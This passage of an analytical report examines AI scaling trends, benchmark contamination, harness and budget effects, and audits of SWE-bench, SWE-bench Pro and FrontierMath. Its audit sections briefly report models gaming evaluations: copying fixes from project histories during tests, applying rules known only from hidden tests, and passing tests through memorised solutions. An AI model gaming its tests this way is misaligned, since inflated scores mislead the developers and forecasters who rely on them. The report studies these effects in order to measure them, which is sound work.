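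How well loss predicts capability seems to depend most on whether the training data change. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that loss tracks capability when the pretraining data stay the same, even if the architecture and model size change. The link is weak when the models come from different developers. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on general web text and compared the ranking with their results on six hard benchmarks. The rank correlation averaged 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Combining several token-by-token measures of how closely each model's predictions matched expert solutions raised the correlation to 0.81. So a task-specific signal exists before a model can solve a task, but the classic scaling laws don't use it. Hoffmann's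 formula would not give the next frontier model's score on a coding benchmark, even with perfect constants.

### Returns to reinforcement learning and inference compute

The formulas above describe pretraining. Since late 2024, developers have also spent heavily on reinforcement learning and on letting models write longer chains of reasoning before they answer.

For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to measure what extra reinforcement learning buys. Performance followed an S-shaped curve, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* writes as

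*r* = *r*₀ + (*A* − *r*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

Here *r* is the success rate after spending compute *C*, *r*₀ is the starting rate and *A* is the ceiling. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. In an invented example with a starting rate of 20%, a ceiling of 70%, *B* = 1 and *C*mid = 10,000 GPU-hours, the model reaches about 25% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 45% after 10,000, 65% after 100,000 and just under 70% after a million. The first two tenfold increases each add about 20 points and the third adds about 4, so a straight line through the middle of the curve would badly overestimate the last gain.

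Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the early part of a training run and correctly predicted how the run would continue up to 100,000 GPU-hours. But 100,000 GPUs could do that much work in an hour, so the result does not show how the largest commercial runs behave. The performance ceiling also depends partly on how success is measured, since no success rate can exceed 100%, and a model that can learn no more from one set of problems may still learn from harder ones.

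A larger model can raise the ceiling. In the same experiments, a much larger model used a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute as one with 8 billion parameters and still overtook it. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size for reinforcement learning grows as a power law in compute, as it does in pretraining. Pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore depend on each other, and returns to both may diminish. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which the gains from later training levelled off as developers spent more on both stages.

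Developers can also use more compute on each answer. The simplest way is to have a model try a problem many times and count it as solved if any attempt passes a check. On a set of short programming problems, Krajewski and colleagues found that −log *Q* fell as a power law in the number of attempts, and fell faster for models with more training compute. Extra attempts therefore help most when a model is already good. The method also requires a way to recognise a right answer. Programmers usually have tests that do this, but many other professions have no equivalent.

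*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, uses charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning with those from more inference compute. Ord estimates that it takes 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest, either increase raises a model's score from roughly 20% to 80%.

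Ord attributes the rapid gains of the first reasoning models to how little was initially spent on reinforcement learning. If that spending starts at 1% of the cost of pretraining, the first hundredfold increase only doubles the total training cost, but the next raises it to about a hundred times the original. Ord concludes that such increases will soon be impractical and that most further gains from this method will have to come from longer reasoning. That would make every answer more expensive, whereas the developer pays for training only once.

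Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. The first objection is serious, because OpenAI published training curves of this kind for only one contest, and the 10,000-to-100 ratio may not hold for other work. The second is compatible with much of what Ord says. If the price of a fixed level of ability falls tenfold in a year but the newest model uses ten times as much reasoning, this year's best model costs as much per answer as last year's did. The falling price therefore helps buyers who are content with last year's ability, but not developers at the frontier.

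### The slowdown reports of 2024

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that pretraining was producing smaller gains than before. The Information wrote in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Days later, Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, as saying that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic.

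That December, Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor responded in the essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* that it was premature to declare the scaling of models dead. They saw industry leaders' quick switch from promising further scaling to promoting inference compute as a reason to give insiders' forecasts little weight. They expected inference compute to bring fast but uneven gains across fields in the short term, and they saw only a weak connection between better models and economic effects.

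OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest model so far, and it cost developers 30 times as much per input token as the older GPT-4o. In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-4.5 solved 36.7% of the problems from AIME 2024, GPT-4o solved 9.3%, and the small reasoning model o3-mini solved 87.3%. Scaling still helped, but on problems with checkable answers OpenAI could get far larger gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, at a much lower price.

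GPT-5, which followed in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch attributed this to the better short-run returns from further training a smaller model. It expected the decline to be temporary because, much as Ord argues, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget, scaling it further raises the total. Newer models usually have larger training runs. Since GPT-5 probably did not, comparing it with GPT-4.5 gives a nonsensical estimate of the returns to compute.

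The results of 2026 went against the broad claim that AI progress was slowing. In April, METR's time horizons were still following the faster trend that began in 2024. The narrower claim, that larger pretraining runs alone were no longer worth the cost, could still be true, because the newer models also used more reinforcement learning and inference compute. Reinforcement learning should also help most on problems whose answers can be checked, so scores on those problems may show a larger recovery than other kinds of work would.

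### Whether the inputs can keep growing

If each step forward requires several times more compute than the last, progress looks steady only while spending grows exponentially, which no company can keep up forever. Garicano and Imas's finding about rising costs is a version of this argument.

Growth in spending on training has to slow within about a decade, but current trends don't show whether that will happen in the second year or the eighth. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates that the cost of the most expensive training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projects that the largest will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. At that rate, a billion-dollar run in 2027 becomes an 80-billion-dollar run in 2032 and a run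 of more than a trillion dollars in 2035.

Physical limits may constrain scaling before money does. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined electricity, chip production, training data and the delays that arise when many chips train one model. It concluded that a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity as the tightest constraint and chips next. Developers can ease the electricity constraint by spreading a run over several sites, while chip supply depends largely on how fast manufacturers expand. Feasible here means only that the power and chips could exist, and someone would still have to pay for them.

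Training data may also become scarce. Hoffmann and colleagues' extrapolation gives 292 trillion tokens for a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters, about 200 times what Chinchilla used. Villalobos and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error, so a single model of that size would use nearly all of it. Developers can reuse text, add images and video, or have models generate training material, and reinforcement learning needs problems with checkable answers more than it needs human prose. It is not yet known how well any of these would replace new text at that scale. Hoffmann's formula can't be used to predict this, because its data term assumes that the model sees new text throughout training.

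Both sides also argue from history. Sceptics point to airliners, which stopped getting faster decades ago. Optimists answer that when transistor density fell behind its old trend, the energy used per computation kept falling, so a limit on one measure did not end progress in computing. The chip example fits AI's recent past fairly well, since developers turned to reinforcement learning when pretraining disappointed, but another substitute may not be ready next time.

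Slower growth in compute would slow gains without stopping them. If training compute grew 1.5-fold each year instead of 4.5-fold, a tenfold increase would take between five and six years instead of about a year and a half, and compute-driven progress would run at roughly a quarter of its present speed. Better algorithms would partly offset the slowdown by getting more from each unit of compute, unless finding them also depends on ever larger experiments.

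## Experiments that change the test and keep the model fixed

Researchers can estimate how much over-optimisation has inflated a score by testing the same model twice and changing one thing about the test. They may write new questions of the same kind, alter the old ones, choose questions published after the model's training ended, or keep the questions and change the conditions. Because the model stays the same, any difference in scores must come from the test or from chance.

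On tests of 1,000 questions or more, chance usually accounts for only a few points of the difference between a model's scores on the old and new questions. Difficulty is a bigger problem, because slightly harder new questions lower the score even of a model that has never seen the old ones. For forecasts, a drop in score matters most when it is larger for newer models than for older ones.

### Fresh versions of familiar problems

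In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered published mathematics problems and gave them to 16 models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each problem, a language model wrote a template with blanks, a generator that fills the blanks with permitted values, and a program that computes the answer. For example, if a problem asks how many apples Alice has left after giving 2 of her 5 to Bob, the template leaves the names and numbers blank, the generator picks new ones, and the program subtracts. Given the original numbers, the program must return the published answer, 3. Six PhD-level auditors solved the new contest problems and accepted all of them.

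| Problem set | Original problems | Average score, originals | Average score, new versions | Models that scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 94.9% | 95.2% | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 58.3% | 57.3% | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 79.2% | 72.1% | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 84.5% | 70.3% | 16 of 16 |

Rewriting the problems barely changed scores on GSM8K, a widely copied set of grade-school problems, or on Beyond-AIME, a hard but much less widely used set of contest problems. Rewriting therefore does not seem to lower scores by itself. Scores clearly fell only on AIME, whose problems are both hard and widely copied. The drop was twice as large for the 2024 contest as for the 2025 one, which had circulated for less time. The rewriting changed both contests' problems by similar amounts, and the 2024 drop was still about twice as large when two other language models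 wrote the new versions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models owed part of their AIME scores to familiarity with particular problems.

That is the most likely explanation, but each contest has only 30 problems. The 95% interval for the 2024 drop, 11.4 to 17.0 points, accounts for differences among the 16 models but not for the luck of which problems were in the contest. Cheng and colleagues describe a model that solved a problem about a square grid, then wrongly applied the same reasoning to a grid that was not square. A model that had memorised the solution would make this mistake, but the new grid may also be harder for anyone. The auditors checked that the new problems were clear and correctly answered, but those checks don't show that the problems were equally difficult. Most of the researchers work at ByteDance, whose own models were among the 16.

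The models mostly kept their order, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the original and new versions of AIME 2024, but GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points, twice the average loss. All 16 models belong to roughly one generation, so the experiment cannot show whether familiarity adds more to scores than it used to.

Coding models show a similar drop. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch, which limits contamination. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo (2026), changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks and updates the marking tests to match. In a rerun reported in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. However, changing a requirement can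 make a task harder, and the rerun did not include a model known to be unfamiliar with DeepSWE for comparison. The drop is therefore an upper limit on the effect of familiarity only if the new tasks are at least as hard as the old ones.

Another kind of alteration largely avoids the problem that a changed test may also be harder. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) of Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks marked by hidden tests. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model treated rules that appear only in the hidden tests as if they were in its instructions. When the auditors edited a task file to contradict such a rule, the model kept applying the old rule, an error that extra difficulty would not produce.

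The previous model, Kimi K3, never stated a hidden rule in that audit. In the preprint's repeat of the audit, K3 stated a hidden rule on 1 of 63 tasks, and K3.1-Pro did so on 9. An AI judge counted these cases, and a model could guess some of the rules. For example, one hidden test checks the vocal ranges in a four-part chorale, and harmony textbooks give similar ranges. Still, this kind of rise from one model to its successor would distort a trend.

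### Tests rebuilt from scratch

Changing the numbers in old problems produces only a narrow range of new ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) instead introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K without help from AI.

GSM1k was written to match GSM8K in difficulty, and three checks suggest that it does. Fourteen people who had not written any of the problems solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 from GSM1k. Other people, asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a group with four GSM8K problems, were right 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Two language models that could not have trained on GSM8K, because they were older than it, did about equally well on both sets.

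The worst models scored about 8% lower on the new GSM1k problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, while the frontier models of the time showed little or no drop. For a model that gets 90% right, chance alone could produce a difference of about 2.3 points between the two sets, so only the larger drops are strong evidence of overfitting. The drops were uneven, so models with similar GSM8K scores got different scores on GSM1k. Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on the new problems. An overfit model could still have learned to solve problems it had not seen. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but solved more than half of the new problems.

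Zhang and colleagues lean towards thinking that the frontier models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The newer GSM8K result from Cheng and colleagues fits this. Familiarity can only raise a model's score on questions it would otherwise get wrong, so a model that can solve 95% of fresh problems can gain at most 5 points, while one that can solve 70% can gain up to 30. A test that models have mastered may therefore show no drop even if its questions are widely available online, so researchers who want to detect over-optimisation need to write new versions of tests that are still hard.

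The best-known rebuilt test is for ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs name the main object in a photograph. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the process that had produced the original test images. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave paid workers the original instructions, and collected 10,000 new images. Programs were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images, a drop about as large as the field's gain over five years.

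After nearly a decade of competition on the same images, over-optimisation was the obvious suspect. It would predict larger drops for later models, whose designers had more earlier results to learn from. In fact the order of the models hardly changed, and accuracy on the new images followed this line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each point gained on the old test brought slightly more than a point on the new one. Between AlexNet, an early neural network, and the best model, accuracy rose 26.4 points on the old images (from 56.5% to 82.9%) and 28.2 points on the new ones (from 44.0% to 72.2%). Extrapolating the old scores would therefore have given about the right rate of progress, even though every model did much worse on the new images. Recht and colleagues recovered the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images, so they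 attribute the drop to slightly harder photographs.

Small choices about which questions to keep can greatly raise or lower models' scores. As Wohnig and colleagues point out, the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five models had all failed. This makes the test unfairly hard for those five and gives any newer model an artificial advantage. Cheng and colleagues tried to write harder versions of AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad problems that its makers had filtered to challenge strong models, but the average score rose from 31.8% to 44.6%. One likely reason is that the models used for filtering had failed some problems partly by bad luck, which did not recur on the new versions.

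### Questions from before and after the training cut-off

Researchers can also use existing questions instead of writing new ones. They can compare a model's scores on questions first published before and after the cut-off date for its training data, which developers usually state. The model cannot have trained on the later questions, so if it does better on the earlier ones, leaked questions or answers may be the reason.

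*Test of Time* (2025) applied this method to mathematics and physics questions from a 26-month period. It covered eight models, two each from the DeepSeek, OpenAI, Gemini and Llama families. The two models in each family had different cut-offs, such as October 2023 for OpenAI's o3-mini and June 2024 for o4-mini, which helps to separate leakage from difficulty. Leakage should make each model's scores fall after its own cut-off, whereas harder questions should lower both models' scores from the same month. The scores did not fall after the cut-offs.

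This counts against a large effect from leaked questions on that material, but it does not rule out contamination. Older texts can contain paraphrases of later questions, like those Spiesberger and colleagues found for programming problems, and these would raise scores on both sides of the date.

Small samples limit other comparisons of this kind. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), AI agents try to rediscover published scientific findings, and a score from 0 to 100 measures how well their claims match the published ones. On tasks of medium difficulty, an agent built on GPT-5 averaged 38.6 for findings published before the cut-off and 31.7 for those published after it. On hard tasks, it averaged 18.2 before and 22.5 after. The 40 tasks are divided among three levels of difficulty, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

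Even a large sample would not remove other differences between the periods before and after a model's knowledge cutoff. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1's predictions for the periods before and after its stated cutoff. The model's top five guesses included a correct one 74.4% of the time in the earlier period and 72.8% in the later, a difference of 1.6 points (95% interval −5.3 to 8.5). According to the paper, even this interval does not show how large the effect of contamination could be, because the topics may also have differed in difficulty.

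Cheng and colleagues propose a stronger test, in which researchers would rewrite two sets of problems, one published before every model's training cut-off and one after. If familiarity causes the drop, scores should fall only on the older set, whereas they would fall on both if rewriting made the problems harder.

### The same games in two harnesses

Scores can also change a lot when the questions stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. It scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published two results for games it does not make public. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider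 Adapter harness.

The harnesses differ in what information they carry forward. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version. The two best scores come from different settings for how long the model reasons, so they are not exactly comparable.

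| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Provider Adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Scores with the adapter are so close to the top that the games no longer distinguish between settings.

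OpenAI had described the mechanism in July, using an earlier model. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI benefits from the higher score because it sells access to its models with these settings, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

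The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, so it suits comparisons between companies and over time. It also tests whether a model can decide what to write down. The Provider Adapter measures a model together with its developer's memory system, which is closer to what customers use. OpenAI uses the same settings in its products and did not design them for these games, so the higher score is not evidence of over-optimisation.

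Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did the same. The mixed comparison shows a gain of 92 points. When both models use the Standard harness, the gain is 55 points, which is still very large.

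### Larger budgets for each answer

Evaluators also decide how much inference compute a model may use. To measure the effect of this choice on frontier models, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and their colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks with much larger token budgets than usual (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The models came from three successive generations at Anthropic and OpenAI, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. The harness reported whether an answer was right in half of the runs and gave no feedback in the other half.

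| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains are not directly comparable, because the budget grew 78-fold for Humanity's Last Exam but less than doubled for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks. HealthBench, which covers medical conversations, is the clearest case of longer work not helping, since a budget 625 times as large added almost nothing. The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems.

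The scoring rule was also generous, since a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the right-or-wrong feedback nearly doubled the gain from the larger budget, from 8.3 to 15.5 points. Exam questions in real use come without such feedback, though programmers can often get it by running their code.

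Newer models usually made better use of large budgets, which matters for measuring trends. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones generally continued to gain. If an old model scores 30% with a small budget and 32% with a large one, and its successor scores 40% and 55%, measured progress is 10 points with the small budget and 23 with the large one. A fixed small budget can therefore understate progress, whereas over-optimisation overstates it. McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer models may have trained on some of the public FrontierMath problems, so both errors may affect the same test.

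The advantage of newer models depended on how they spent the budget. When McFadyen and colleagues split it across ten separate attempts, newer models gained less than older ones, partly because they already solved more problems in a single long run. The researchers therefore recommend comparing generations under the same rules and over the same wide range of budgets, which is expensive on long tasks. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of one experiment, in which Claude models wrote a compiler for the C programming language, at about $20,000, far too much to repeat for hundreds of tasks.

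## Audits of benchmarks and leaderboards

Auditors look for faults in a benchmark's tasks and answer keys, and in how its results reach the public. They have little time, because even benchmarks built to be very hard now last only a year or two.

| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Later best score | Months between | Changes to the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | under 5% (March 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) | 11 | none known |
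| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 | 12 problems corrected, 7 removed |
| Humanity's Last Exam | under 10% (January 2025) | just under 40% (early 2026) | 12 | cut from 3,000 questions to 2,500 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33% (August 2024) | 80.9% (February 2026) | 18 | none, but OpenAI stopped using it |

The later scores include dates because newer models may have beaten them. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think achieved the score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 means it solved 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. The figure for Humanity's Last Exam is the launch score plus the 30-point gain in Stanford HAI's index.

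Changes in the models are not the only reason the launch and later scores differ. Epoch AI raised the token budget for FrontierMath tenfold in November 2025, and by September 2026 it was marking models on corrected problems. The question filtering for Humanity's Last Exam also lowered its launch scores. The table is therefore a better guide to when each benchmark began to saturate than to how much the models' ability grew.

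### How many benchmarks have saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text-based benchmarks, which they took mainly from developers' own reports and from widely cited papers. For each one they compared the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the error to be expected in that gap:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

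Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the two scores as fractions, and SE is the standard error of their difference. The saturation index *S* is close to 1 when the gap between the scores is small compared with SE, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues classify an index of at least 0.7 as high. By that standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

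The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error. In ordinary statistics, the squared error shrinks in proportion to the number of questions, *n*. They used the square root of *n* instead, so that a few enormous test sets would not dominate the results. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 87%. The index is 0.91 (very high) with the square root, but 0.11 (low) with *n* itself. The ranking of benchmarks is much more reliable than the count. In their own check, switching to *n* hardly changed the ranking (a correlation of 0.92), but left only 18.3% of the benchmarks in the same band, out of five.

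The formula measures how close the scores are, regardless of how high they are, so a high index also does not mean that models have mastered a benchmark. Five models stuck at about 30% would produce a high index. Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation, and expect that a better kind of model could spread the scores out again.

Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years, but this difference could be due to chance. Benchmarks with more questions had lower indices. This is partly a result of the formula, since more questions mean a smaller error.

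Akhtar and colleagues found similar saturation indices for private and public benchmarks, and they advise against relying on secrecy alone. However, only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy halved the share that saturate, from about one in two to one in four, the expected number among four benchmarks would fall from two to one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Saturation is also a different problem from inflated scores. Models can saturate a secret test by getting better at the task, and secrecy may still have kept its questions out of their training data.

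Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented faults, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or contamination. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel call saturation on a benchmark with known faults the worst case, because it makes people falsely confident that a question about capability is settled.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

Each SWE-bench task comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report or request and the code as it stood before the project's fix, and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests taken from that fix. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

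OpenAI re-examined SWE-bench Verified after the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, to find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

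In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, which the instructions never mention, so a model that solves the problem using a different function name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the instructions did not mention. One of these came from a fix for three separate faults in a mathematics library, and its tests cover all three although the instructions describe only one.

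OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because models often failed them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500. A model that solved everything else would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. Much of the slowdown in scores could therefore have come from the tests, and a forecaster who read it as a slowdown in ability would have been misled.

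Models could still pass some of the faulty tests, which suggests inflated scores as well. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an edit_only parameter that the instructions do not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and the software version that introduced it, details that OpenAI traced to the published release notes. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, which is an upper limit on what memory added through them, because some of the successes may have been good guesses.

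OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely. It gave GPT-5 the solution to each task and had it question OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini wrote out the main change with its line numbers. Because GPT-5 could have given away the solutions in its questions, a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The examples show that all three models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores.

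OpenAI audited tasks that models fail, so it could find tests that reject good code. It would have missed most tests that accept bad code, because models would usually pass those tasks.

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety also adopted it for its public dashboard as a clearer signal of advanced coding ability, according to the center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

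In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post by someone who independently audited the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. This is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but a broken task can still be solvable.

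This time OpenAI also found tests that let incomplete fixes pass. This was the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. Excluding those tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark has faults that can reject correct work. A model that followed the instructions exactly and never guessed an unstated requirement would score about 75 to 77%, below the best score of 80.3%.

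So the best model had probably passed some tests by meeting requirements nobody had given it. It may have inferred them from nearby code, which is a real skill, or it may have seen the original fix. Some models did find the fix during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because models were copying solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

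Broken tasks cannot account for the whole rise in scores on SWE-bench Pro. Even if the early models had failed all 249 broken tasks and the latest had passed them all, that would explain only 34 of the 57 points gained. The other 23 would have to come from sound tasks, through better programming, contamination or copying.

### Errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of original problems written by professional mathematicians, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, which is often a large whole number and so is hard to guess. Few people can check the solutions, so mistakes in the answer key are hard to spot.

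When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors. In May 2026 it announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch released a revised version on 12 June, after people had checked the flagged problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, 19 of 50 needed correction or removal.

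Some of those errors had probably made the benchmark look harder than it was. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025), Epoch AI pooled all its past runs on Tiers 1 to 3 and found that the models had together solved 165 of the 290 private problems at least once. It also did 32 runs with GPT-5. A single run solved 29% of the problems on average, and all 32 together solved 46%, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 to 32 added 1.5. Epoch estimated that even with unlimited runs, GPT-5 would solve less than 50% of the problems, and all the models together less than 70%.

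A wrong answer key would create such a ceiling, since a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong on every attempt. Epoch allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and concluded that another 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the day. It later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers. These probably included some of the 125 private problems that no model had solved. If so, fewer problems were out of reach than Epoch had concluded.

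Errors of this kind lower scores more as models improve. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 20% of the problems. A model that can solve 10% of the problems scores 8%, losing 2 points to the errors. A later model that can solve 90% scores 72%, losing 18. Ability has grown by 80 points but the score by only 64, so the scores understate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

Correcting the key can then overstate the gain if new scores are compared with old ones. In the same example, the later model's score rises from 72% to 90%, which is 82 points above the early model's old score of 8%. A fair comparison has to mark both models on the corrected problems. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a marketing agency, reports that the correction to FrontierMath raised scores across the board and left the rankings much as they were. The rise from about 5%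 to 97.6% on Tier 4 compares a score on the old version with one on the new. A model scoring about 5% could solve few of the problems, so errors in the key could not have lowered its score much, and the distortion is probably a few points at most.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an earlier correction, made in January 2026, to two Tier 4 problems. The marking program for one problem was faulty and had rejected correct answers from five versions of OpenAI's models. The other problem was misstated, so Epoch corrected it and retested only the models that had scored over 10%, two of which solved it. Few of the weaker models would have been likely to solve it. Each problem was worth about 2 points, and all the credit went to recent models.

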